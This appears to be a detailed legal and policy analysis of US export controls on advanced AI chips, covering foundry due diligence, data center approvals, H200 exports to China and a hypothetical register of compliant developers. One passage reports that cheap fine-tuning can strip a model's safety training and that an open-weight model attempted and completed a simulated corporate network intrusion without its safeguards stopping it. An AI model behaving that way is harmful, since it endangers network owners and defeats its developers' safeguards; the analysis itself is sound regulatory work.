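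The letters concerned models rather than chips, but the trusted partners had much the same status as a compliant developer would. They were on a government list, so they could receive a controlled item without a license. It is much less clear how another company could have joined them. The second letter cited "appropriate safeguards" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols and standards, which the letter did not specify. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical parameters that concern it, so that all developers know whether their models have them.

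Anthropic objected to the standard as well as the procedure. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's argument that a narrow way around safeguards should not be cause for a recall, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal basis but thinks the government's security concern was grounded in fact. An agency that learns of a dangerous flaw may well need to act before anyone has written detailed criteria. That is a reason for a short emergency power, but not for leaving the ordinary criteria unwritten.

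A June executive order took a softer approach for future models. According to S&P Global, it lets developers give the government access up to 30 days before release and help choose trusted partners. Because the arrangement is voluntary, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next laboratory to cooperate.

### Losing status and getting it back

Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The first letter explained how to apply for a license but set no end date. A review that BIS carried out with the company ended the restriction. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models.

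Restoration can also be quick for companies trading in ordinary goods. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025) reported that Arrow Electronics, an electronics distributor, had BIS's approval to resume normal business ten days after it took action. But neither example gives a developer a timetable it could rely on. New York's law involves smaller stakes but protects developers better, because the state must give notice and hold a hearing before it penalizes a developer for failing to file. A rule that can cut off a company's chip supply should offer at least those protections, along with time to correct the fault and a deadline for deciding on reinstatement.

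A developer that loses its compliant status can't get more chips, but it can keep using the ones it has unless the license or a domestic law prohibits it. An export license covers a transaction, and there may never be another one after the chips are lawfully installed. Regulators could require the developer to sell its chips to a compliant developer, but a forced sale takes time, and emptying a large data center would harm customers who did nothing wrong.

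Developers that rent computing power are much more exposed, because a cloud provider can end their access within hours. The same decision would therefore stop a small tenant immediately but let one of the largest laboratories keep running its own data centers for years. A fair rule might give tenants a notice period. For owners, it might need a direct power to restrict particular training runs, which export law does not clearly provide.

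### What export law can reach

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for most of what BIS does. According to BIS, the Act authorizes the government to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It also lets the government list foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security and foreign policy, and restrict what goes to them.

Outside the United States, BIS could list a reckless developer or perhaps define an end use, such as training frontier models without adequate security. It would have to present the danger as a threat to national security or foreign policy, which is easy for a model that helps people break into computer networks but harder for a late transparency report.

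The listing power covers foreign persons, though, so it doesn't apply to an American laboratory. Export law also doesn't cover chips that the laboratory buys and uses in the United States, and the November 2026 rule leaves this gap open. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the rule's remote-access controls as covering certain foreign data center activities.

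The June letters did reach an American developer at home, but by controlling its models instead of its chips. They treated access by a foreign person as an export, even when that person was an employee in the United States. Mayer Brown calls this use of the law novel, and it is a weak basis for a permanent system. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export, and a bill to give it authority over remote access was still pending in Congress. The letters cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, yet they covered every foreign person in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

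The movement of unfinished chips might give a foundry rule another legal basis. Sending a die from Taiwan to a packaging plant in Malaysia is a reexport, and BIS could make permission depend on the designer's promise to sell the finished chips only to compliant developers, even within the United States. This approach is untested, and a court might see it as an attempt to regulate domestic sales through export law. It also would not cover chips that companies fabricate, package and install inside the United States.

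New laws would be a safer basis. New York and Illinois already bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. According to Crowell & Moring, the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. Neither law mentions chips, but both are closer than export control to a license for developing frontier AI domestically. A federal version could apply directly to domestic chip sales and cloud services.

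### A model clause and three invented companies

The clause below is an illustration that no legislature or agency has proposed. It assumes that Congress has passed a statute covering domestic sales as well as exports.

> 1. A covered developer is a person that, together with its affiliates, (a) has trained or plans to train an AI model using more than 10^26 operations of its own, or (b) owns, rents or has on order advanced AI chips with a combined total processing performance above 160 million.
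>
> 2. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner.
>
> 3. The Agency shall enter a covered developer in a public register if:
> (a) the developer is not on the Entity List, companies on that list do not together own half or more of it, and neither it nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country;
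> (b) an independent auditor has found within the past 12 months that it meets the Agency's minimum standards for securing model weights, containing models during testing and internal use, and checking customers; and
> (c) it agrees to report any theft of model weights or failure of containment within 72 hours.
>
> 4. No person may supply advanced AI chips, or rent out their computing power, to a covered developer that is not in the register.
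>
> 5. The Agency may remove a developer from the register after written notice, 30 days to correct the fault, and a hearing. If it finds an imminent danger, it may immediately suspend a developer for up to 14 days. It shall decide on reinstatement within 60 days of an application. A removed developer may keep using chips it owns but may transfer them only to a registered developer.

The chip threshold in paragraph 1 equals about 10,000 H100s.

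Alder is a large American laboratory with 150,000 H100s in Texas and a smaller site in Norway. The clause covers Alder under either threshold, and Alder passes every status test. Suppose an auditor finds that hundreds of contractors can copy its unreleased weights, and Alder does not fix this in time. The agency removes Alder from the register, and new chips stop arriving. Alder can still train on the 150,000 it has, with the same contractors, so removal penalizes Alder but leaves the weights exposed. A direct order to secure the weights would work faster. If the clause rested on export law alone, removal would have even less effect, because it would stop only deliveries to Norway, and Alder could have the chips sent to Texas instead.

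Birch is a Singapore company that rents 2,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center. Its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The whole group owns or rents 6,000 H100s and has never trained a model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Paragraph 3 would bar Birch from registering because of its parent, but Birch does not have to register because the group is below both thresholds. The data center can keep serving Birch, subject to existing BIS rules.

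This is a drafting mistake. The size threshold belongs with the conduct tests, because audits are expensive and only worthwhile for large developers. If the purpose of the ownership and headquarters tests is to keep computing power from certain countries, they should apply to smaller buyers and tenants too. Paragraph 4 could include these tests, with an exemption for very small amounts so that a Chinese-owned medical imaging company could still rent a few chips. The corrected version would still have the usual defect of a status test, since Birch could qualify the day after its parent sold control to a Japanese group, with the same staff and models.

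Cedar, a twelve-person startup in Chicago, downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can obtain) and fine-tunes it on 64 rented H100s for a week. The original developer used 2 × 10^26 operations, and Cedar uses about 1.5 × 10^22, less than 0.01 percent of that. Cedar is not a covered developer because paragraph 1 counts only a company's own operations. It would also fall far below the EU's one-third threshold. Under wording like California's, a regulator could argue that the original computation counts toward Cedar's total. Cedar would then need the same yearly audit as Alder, which few startups could afford.

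Leaving Cedar out does carry a risk. Gomes cites experiments by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. The models that can be fine-tuned in this way are also getting more capable. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. It completed the intrusion in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Rules on releasing weights or on misuse could address that danger, but a chip rule would have little effect, because a company could remove a model's safeguards with far fewer than 64 H100s.

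## What US law already requires of foundries

A clause like that would need a new statute, but foundries already have a legal duty to check some of the chip designers they manufacture for. BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule on January 16, 2025, a few months after the Sophgo case came to light, and required compliance from January 31. Under the rule, a foundry must treat every advanced logic chip as a powerful AI chip unless a company that BIS trusts gives it grounds not to.

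### A presumption about every advanced chip

The rule covers any "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", BIS's term for a logic chip that passes the advanced-node test (16/14 nanometers or below, or non-planar transistors). The definition doesn't mention AI, so it also includes phone, car and network chips made with the same technology, many of which will never be used in a data center.

When a foundry or packaging company wants to export, reexport or transfer such a chip, it must presume that the chip falls under ECCN 3A090.a and that its designer intended or marketed it for data centers. While this presumption stands, the company cannot use the easier treatment given to chips for other uses. Those chips are outside the entry if their TPP is below 4,800. If it is higher, they may qualify for a license exception, a standing permission to ship without applying for a license.

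A foundry that fails to overcome the presumption must comply with every license requirement for the most powerful AI chips. It may still make and store the chips, because the rule restricts shipments, not production. Like other export controls, the rule also doesn't cover domestic deliveries, such as those from a plant in Arizona to a packaging company in Texas. A compliant foundry in the full sense would therefore need a duty broader than this rule.

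The presumption binds only foundries and packaging companies. A designer or distributor that later ships the same chip classifies it by its actual performance. TSMC might therefore have to treat a chip as an AI chip even though the chip's designer could later lawfully ship it as an ordinary one.

### How a foundry can overcome it

A foundry can rely on a designer's datasheet or other statement of a chip's TPP and performance density (roughly, TPP relative to silicon area) if BIS has approved the designer or the designer meets the criteria for authorized status. If those figures put the chip outside ECCN 3A090.a, the foundry no longer has to presume that the chip falls under it. There is no limit on the number of transistors, so Apple, an approved designer, could clear a very large laptop processor this way.

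Nvidia is also approved, but an accurate datasheet for the H100 would only confirm the presumption. The designer's status still matters for such chips because of a license exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies ship controlled AI chips for development, production or storage. The recipient must be a private company outside Macau and the D:5 countries, with no headquarters or ultimate parent there. For chips under ECCN 3A090.a, the foundry rule limited the exception to those from approved or authorized designers. Companies can use the exception to move dies from a foundry to a packaging plant, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept it.

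If the designer has neither status, the foundry needs an attestation that the final package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry can make this attestation itself if it packages the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries. If an approved packaging company packages the chip, that company can make the attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule gives no higher limit for 2028, so read literally, it lowers the limit back to 30 billion for that year. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to cover 2028 as well.

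The count itself is an approximation:

approximated transistor count of a die = transistor density of the process × area of the die

The foundry or packaging company adds up the results for all the advanced logic dies in the package. This prevents a customer from evading the limit by ordering dies that each fall just under it and having another company combine several of them into one powerful processor.

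The formula uses the maximum transistor density of the manufacturing process, so it can greatly overestimate a chip's transistor count. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction issued that February, lets companies use standard design tools to estimate the actual count from the chip's layout file. If a process fits up to 100 million transistors into a square millimeter, a die of 320 square millimeters would count as having 32 billion and fail, but the layout file might show only 27 billion, which would pass.

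The closing paragraph of the corrected text also appears to contain an error. Read literally, it requires foundries to presume that chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors are AI chips unless an approved designer has vouched for them, which would contradict the transistor limits a few lines earlier. BIS must have meant the presumption to apply to chips above the limit, as it does in the January preamble.

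### Why BIS counts transistors

The legal threshold for AI chips is about computing power, but BIS chose to judge chips by their manufacturing process and number of transistors because customers might lie about computing power and foundries would have trouble catching them. A foundry's contract may forbid it to analyze the customer's design file, and even with the file, performance can be hard to assess. But a foundry always knows which process it is using, and it can work with the packaging company to establish the number of transistors.

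The older red flag, which applied to chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, was also too lenient. BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still reach the thresholds in ECCN 3A090, and a foundry with an order for a 45-billion-transistor chip had no guidance on how to verify the customer's claims about it.

BIS may be too optimistic in considering it "very unlikely" that a chip below the new limits is an advanced AI chip. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, or about 198 per billion transistors. At that ratio, a chip would reach the TPP threshold of 4,800 with about 24 billion transistors, well under the transistor limit. Although chips don't scale this neatly, because every chip needs some circuits that do no calculation, a designer as good as Nvidia might well be able to fit a controlled AI chip under the limit.

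Passing the transistor test doesn't change a chip's classification. If TSMC knew that a 25-billion-transistor chip had a TPP of 4,900, the chip would still fall under ECCN 3A090.a and the usual license requirements would apply. The test only removes the presumption, which leaves the foundry relying on what it knows or has reason to know.

### Approved and authorized designers

BIS started with a list of 33 approved designers that it and other agencies had vetted. Most are chip or technology companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek, but the list also includes Boeing, Sony and the payments company Block. A second list names 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also run foundries.

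Any other designer can apply unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS excludes those companies because they might face "significant pressure" to give foundries false information. An applicant must have designed chips before or have credible plans to do so. It describes its ownership and any ties to governments or armed forces, lists the advanced chips it expects to design and their known end uses, and agrees to let US officials inspect its premises.

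The End-User Review Committee, made up of several US agencies, decides whether to approve a designer's application. It can consider the applicant's compliance with US export controls, its business relationships, its home country's export controls, and its ability to guard against "the misuse and diversion of computing resources". BIS can later suspend or revoke the approval. An approved designer must report material changes and ask for its listing to be modified if control of the company changes. Rejection creates no new license requirement, and a rejected applicant may apply again.

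Authorized status is a stopgap for designers that BIS has not yet vetted, and it requires no decision by BIS. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, two US lists made up largely of partners in international export control agreements. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also give the foundry the information it needs for its reports to BIS.

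After April 13, 2026, a chip designer was also going to have to apply for approval to get authorized status, and that status would end 180 days after the application. A week before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026. The bureau wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications. It expected about 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers as a result.

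Unless BIS moves the date again, designers that have not applied will lose authorized status at the end of the year. The wording could also penalize those that applied early. A designer that applies on December 30, 2026 keeps its status for 180 days, until June 28, 2027. For one that applied on June 1, 2026, the 180 days ran out on November 28. It is still authorized in December under the older, easier conditions, but if the wording is read literally, it would lose its status at the new year unless BIS had decided on its application by then. BIS's summary of the extension suggests a more lenient reading, in which the 180 days begin after December 31.

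### What the foundry asks and reports

When a foundry makes chips for an authorized designer, it must complete a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions if the chips fall under ECCN 3A090.a or it must presume they do. Some questions concern whether the designer is a real company, including whether it has a website, whether its phone number matches the country of its address, and whether public records contradict its description of its business. Others concern whether its name, address or senior managers match the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted parties, and whether any company in its corporate group is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

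The last group of questions covers common signs of diversion, such as a designer ordering more chips than a company of its size could use, paying above the market price, or naming a freight forwarder as the final destination. If the answer to any question is "yes", the foundry must resolve that red flag before going ahead.

Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS the completed form, along with the designer's contact details, the names of the chips and how many it sold to the designer. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, and those few can report on a much larger number of designers. The foundry doesn't have to report on a designer once that designer is on the approved list.

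BIS expected the rule to produce 375 more license applications a year. It also expected 1,704 more submissions connected with license exceptions and the two approved lists, which it estimated would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That is too little time to find out who really controls an unfamiliar company, though it might be enough to fill in a form.

The reports to BIS show how many chips TSMC sold to a designer in a quarter, but not which server makers, cloud providers or AI developers received them.

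### Doubts about enforcement

The chip industry had until March 14, 2025 to comment on the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) is dated that day and covers the rule and related controls on chipmaking and advanced computing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the foundry rule days after the AI Diffusion Rule and linked the two. A foundry that couldn't overcome the presumption needed a license to ship the chip anywhere in the world, but this requirement was in a paragraph that the Diffusion Rule had rewritten. BIS's February correction confirmed that the worldwide requirement applied to chips under the presumption, while other chips under ECCN 3A090.a needed licenses only for the three country groups.

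In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It did not withdraw the foundry rule, but a foundry could reasonably wonder whether it still needed a license to send a presumed AI chip to Germany, for example. BIS took 18 months to issue the replacement it had promised. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear throughout that period which elements of the Diffusion Rule remained valid.

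In August 2026, Representative John Moolenaar sent a letter calling for the government to enforce the foundry rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes the purpose as ensuring that "chipmakers conduct adequate due diligence on their customers". The letter came 19 months after BIS issued the rule, which suggests that enforcement was weak, or at least hard to see from outside. It doesn't show that foundries ignored the rule. TSMC was still checking some Chinese designs against the US limits, and BIS extended the deadline for authorized designers in April, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had abandoned the rule.

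### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule ended most of this doubt. It formally rescinded the worldwide license requirement. It kept the foundry rule's presumption but made it much harder to overcome for designers from certain countries.

이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a South Korean technology newspaper article, that foundries and packaging companies can no longer use a transistor count for some designers. This restriction applies if the designer is located in, or its ultimate parent is headquartered in, one of the three country groups or one of the five countries that BIS added in November (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). For these designers, only approved or authorized status is enough.

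Chinese designers can get neither approved nor authorized status. Foundries must now treat these designers' advanced logic chips as AI chips under export controls, whatever their use. A Singaporean designer with no Chinese parent can apply for approval, but it cannot use authorized status in the meantime because Singapore is in neither Group A:1 nor Group A:5.

According to 이, the aim was to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces small enough to stay under the transistor limit. BIS describes the purpose more generally as government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced production in third countries. If a chip can reach the AI threshold with fewer than 30 billion transistors, as the H100's figures suggest, BIS had good reason to distrust an unvetted designer's transistor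 count.

The burden falls on honest designers in the listed countries. As 이 explains, the transistor count was mainly useful to small and medium-sized designers without approved status. A small Malaysian company that designs car chips now needs BIS's approval or a foundry willing to apply for licenses, even though its chips have not changed. Korean packaging companies may also lose business, because fewer designers can now benefit from attestations by Samsung and the five other Korean companies on the approved packaging list.

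BIS is accepting comments on the changes until January 19, 2027, though they are already in force.

### Where the presumption still matters

Before November 2026, a foundry that couldn't overcome the presumption needed a license for every destination, at least on paper. That worldwide requirement is gone, so the presumption now only determines how the foundry must classify the chip. Whether the foundry needs a license depends on the other rules for chips in that class.

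On a plain reading, a foundry needs a license to ship to any country in the three listed groups (apart from certain allies) or to the five added countries. It may also need one to ship anywhere else if the chips are going to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to a data center that serves such companies.

The presumption now has a fairly narrow effect, targeting particular countries and companies. For example, if a designer in Chile, which is on none of these lists, has a chip too large to pass the transistor test, TSMC must classify it as an AI chip but can send it to a customer in Germany without a license. In January 2025, TSMC would have needed one.

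Packaging can bring the license requirement back. If the Chilean designer has its chip packaged in Malaysia, TSMC's delivery to the packaging plant is a shipment to a listed destination. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception would not apply, because the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The designer could avoid the requirement by having the chip packaged in Taiwan, as long as the finished chips weren't then going to a listed destination.

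### How TSMC and Samsung responded

TSMC reacted within a day or so. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report citing two people familiar with the matter, describes an instruction to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer obtains a US export license. TSMC will generally limit Chinese designers to its older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

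The limits on memory and packaging seem to go further than the presumption requires. Conventional 28-nanometer chips are not "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", so the presumption doesn't apply to them. However, ECCN 3A090.a covers any chip with enough computing power, whatever process the foundry used. A designer could try to reach the threshold by combining many older dies with fast memory, and TSMC may not want to judge such designs.

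TSMC also told its staff to look more closely at customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. The checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. Such checks are sensible because the new restrictions depend on where a designer's ultimate parent is, and a front company in Taiwan could otherwise pass as an authorized designer.

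TSMC said only that it was aware of the rules and would comply. One of Reuters' sources said some Chinese AI chip designers had been able to use TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements. If the source is right, AI chips had been passing the transistor count or a similar technical check for nearly two years, perhaps legally, if each chip stayed under the thresholds.

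Samsung's response is less well documented. The Straits Times cites a Financial Times report that Samsung and TSMC had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. TecStudio's *Regra dos EUA exige mais checagem da Samsung Foundry para clientes chineses* (2026) reports that Samsung's foundry business will have to check Chinese customers more closely and may need licenses to make advanced chips for them.

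These reactions are encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate through foundries. The law covers only shipments, but TSMC stopped production orders too, presumably because it makes no sense to produce wafers it cannot deliver. The speed of the response also shows how much leverage the United States has over a foreign company.

### One chip under both versions

The Heron is a hypothetical chip that analyzes video from traffic cameras. TSMC makes it on a 7-nanometer process that fits up to 100 million transistors into a square millimeter, and packages it in Taiwan. Its single die is 250 square millimeters, so the formula gives 25 billion transistors. It has no high-bandwidth memory, and its TPP of 1,200 is below every computing threshold in ECCN 3A090. None of the possible designers below is on the Entity List or has approved status.

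| Designer and its ultimate parent | Before November 19, 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | TSMC attests to the transistor count and needs no license | TSMC needs a license to deliver anywhere |
| Singapore | TSMC attests to the transistor count and needs no license | TSMC needs a license to deliver to Singapore, but not to Germany |
| Taiwan (authorized) | The designer's datasheet or the transistor count is enough | No change, but the designer must apply for approval to stay authorized after December 31 |
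| Chile | TSMC attests to the transistor count and needs no license | No change |

The Heron is equally harmless in every row. In the Singapore case, TSMC could ship it directly to a German customer without a license but would need one to ship it to the chip's own designer, which seems unintended. The designer could fix this by getting BIS's approval, after which its datasheet would be enough.

Suppose the designer builds a second chip, the Kestrel, with the same number of transistors but a TPP of 4,900. It is an AI chip under ECCN 3A090.a. Before November 19, the Shanghai company could have hidden this from TSMC and passed based on the transistor count. It no longer can, but the Chilean and Taiwanese companies still could, and the Taiwanese company could also give TSMC a false datasheet. The November rule uses designers' countries to reduce the number who can cheat, but it does not give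 TSMC a better way to tell a Heron from a Kestrel.

### What a compliant-foundry rule could borrow

The foundry rule's default is its most useful feature for a rule about AI developers. A foundry must presume that a chip is restricted until it has contrary evidence from a source the government trusts, so it gains nothing by failing to ask. This is a large improvement on the ordinary knowledge standard. The public lists are also useful because a foundry can check them in minutes instead of investigating each designer from scratch.

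The foundry rule mainly separates AI chips from other chips. A rule about compliant developers would concern chips like the H100, for which the presumption is correct. For those chips, the foundry rule determines which license exceptions are available and gives BIS some information about lesser-known designers, but it does not distinguish one AI developer from another.

The approved chip designers include Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, which also develop AI. BIS did not require them to show how they test models, secure model weights or check their own customers. It approved them because it expects them to be honest about their chips and unlikely to divert those chips. Meta could remain on the list even if it abandoned all its safety practices. AI developers that design no chips have no reason to be on it, however careful they are.

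Chip designers applying for approved status must state the known end uses of their chips, and the committee can consider how well they guard against the misuse of computing resources. BIS could expand these provisions into a condition that approved designers sell advanced chips only to compliant developers, or to cloud providers that rent only to them. It could then suspend a designer that broke the condition, and foundries would have to stop relying on that designer's statements. If Nvidia were suspended, it could lose the exception for shipments between production sites, which would be a serious penalty.

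A designer's promise to sell only to compliant developers would be much weaker evidence than its statement of a chip's TPP, though. A foundry or government laboratory can check the stated TPP by measuring the chip, which already exists, but the promise is about what the designer and several other companies will do over the next few years. US law comes closest to following chips that far in its controls on data centers, whose operators at least know who is renting their machines.

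## Licensing data centers and their customers

A data center operator knows which companies rent its chips and can cut them off, so regulators can apply conditions about users more easily there than at a foundry. BIS has tried approving some companies in advance, so that suppliers can ship to them without a separate license each time, and requiring licenses for chips going to operators with certain customers.

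### Approving a company in advance

Advance approval began with the validated end user program, which BIS set up in 2007 for companies in China and soon extended to India. In October 2007, BIS gave one of the earliest approvals to the Chinese operations of Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment.

The program's rules, published in the Federal Register (2024), let either the company or one of its suppliers apply, listing the items the company wants. The End-User Review Committee uses much the same criteria as for chip designers, and also considers whether the company has used such items properly in the past.

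An approval covers only the listed items at the listed addresses. AMD's entry lists its Shanghai buildings by number. In China, companies may use the items only for civil purposes, and they need BIS's permission to pass them on. Before the first shipment, the supplier must get a certification from the company about the end use. BIS can suspend or revoke the approval.

A register of compliant AI developers could work similarly, but BIS can remove companies from its list for its own reasons. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports that BIS removed three companies in December 2024, in a package that also added 140 entities to the Entity List.

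In August 2025 BIS announced that the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, would lose their status at the end of the year. TSMC's plant in Nanjing lost its status too. BIS called the arrangement a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, but did not accuse the three chipmakers of misusing equipment. The US government then let the plants keep receiving equipment in 2026 under one-year licenses. An AI developer planning a data center that takes three years to build would want more certainty than a one-year license provides.

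### The data center version

In October 2024, BIS created a version of the program for data centers. It had extended its license requirements for AI chips to many more countries a year earlier, and now wanted a quicker route for operators it trusted. Operators could apply for sites in any country where the chips needed a license, except D:5 countries.

The application required an operator to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it, and to disclose any dealings with companies on US restricted-party lists. The operator also had to describe the physical security at each site, its cybersecurity plan, how it logged activity, and how it managed its tenants' access. A "technology control plan" had to set out how much computing power each end use required. The host country's government was expected to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use.

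BIS could tailor the conditions to each operator. Its examples included barring people who work for companies or countries of concern, and limiting how much computing power those companies and countries could get. Every six months, an approved operator had to report which chips it had, how it was using them, who its customers were, and what those customers were doing with the chips. US officials could check the records on site. The operator could move chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites.

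BIS would learn far more about users from these reports than it could from a foundry, though it expected only ten applications. It would learn less about how those users develop AI. The report on a customer that trains a language model on 4,000 chips would be the same whether or not the customer tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made this kind of approval the normal way to build large data centers in much of the world. It required licenses worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies would have had fairly free access. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to exports to Macau and the D:5 countries. Most other countries were in the middle tier, where the rule would have limited how much computing power they could import.

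The rule split data center approvals into two types. Companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply for "universal" status. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, this status let them build in specified locations without further authorizations, except in arms-embargoed countries. "National" status was for companies based elsewhere and came with country-by-country caps. Smaller buyers could use a license exception, but JD Supra notes that BIS required advance notice of any shipment with a combined TPP of 3.2 million or more, about 200 H100s.

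According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the Diffusion Rule also required a license to export the weights of closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10^26 operations. California later chose the same threshold for its safety law. The license requirement would have made some AI developers directly answerable to BIS for where their weights went, but not for how they tested their models.

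BIS never enforced any of this, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on model weights too, as Morrison Foerster explains. Industry and allied governments had protested against the Diffusion Rule, and they would probably also resist a worldwide rule about compliant developers.

### H200-class chips for China

For China, BIS turned to conditions on individual sales. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the government would ease its policy on Nvidia's H200, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS considers exports to China and Macau case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also make a series of certifications, and without them BIS presumes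 that it will refuse.

Several certifications protect American buyers. The exports must not delay any US customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for US users. For each product, the exporter can send China and Macau at most half the total computing power it has shipped to US users. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for the Chinese market has no US sales, so its limit would be zero.

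The condition on foundry capacity ties a foundry's production to the eventual users of its chips, which is unusual in US export law. But the exporter makes the promise on the foundry's behalf, and the promise does no more than protect American customers' place in the queue.

Other certifications concern the recipient. The exporter must describe the recipient's physical security and customer screening, and confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use. It must also list any remote users located in China, Russia or six other places, or with a parent company there.

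If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the recipient will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed to BIS, unless BIS agrees. Conditions on what happens to a finished model are rare, and this one conflicts with open-weight releases because publishing weights would presumably count as transferring them to undisclosed users. Alibaba, for example, runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models.

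Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter stated. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on their way to China, and the importer pays a 25 percent duty when they enter the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

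BIS still denies licenses by default for Chinese companies' data centers outside China. A Chinese cloud provider therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Kuala Lumpur, where US officials could inspect them much more easily.

Sales started slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* argued that the conditions would make large-scale exports difficult and noted that sales also depended on the Chinese government letting companies buy the chips. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers. The company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

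### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips instead of buying them. The headquarters test covered sales to their subsidiaries abroad, in countries such as Malaysia, Quartz (2026) reported. It did not cover renting, because BIS had advised since 2009 that cloud computing was outside its regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

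The November 2026 rule gets around that advice by controlling the chips instead of the rental service. Its new section 744.24 requires a license to export, reexport or transfer AI chips if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Computing power is significant if its combined TPP is more than 12 million, which takes at least 758 H100s.

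The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. It is unusual for BIS to issue a rule it did not write.

Birch, the invented Singapore company with a parent in Shanghai, rents 2,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center, with a combined TPP of about 31.7 million. If the data center was already serving Birch when the rule came out, it has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If it doesn't get one, it must reduce Birch's share to 757 chips or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but weaker for one that has all the chips it needs.

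If the data center takes on Birch as a new customer in 2027, it needs a license before serving Birch, even if the chips have been installed for years. The change of customer counts as an in-country transfer, whether or not the operator took part in the original export. The rule's most useful feature for regulating developers is that the license requirement still applies to the chips after their first sale.

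The rule also applies to US-made chips built into foreign servers if the supplier knows about a prohibited use. Such a supplier cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with little US content.

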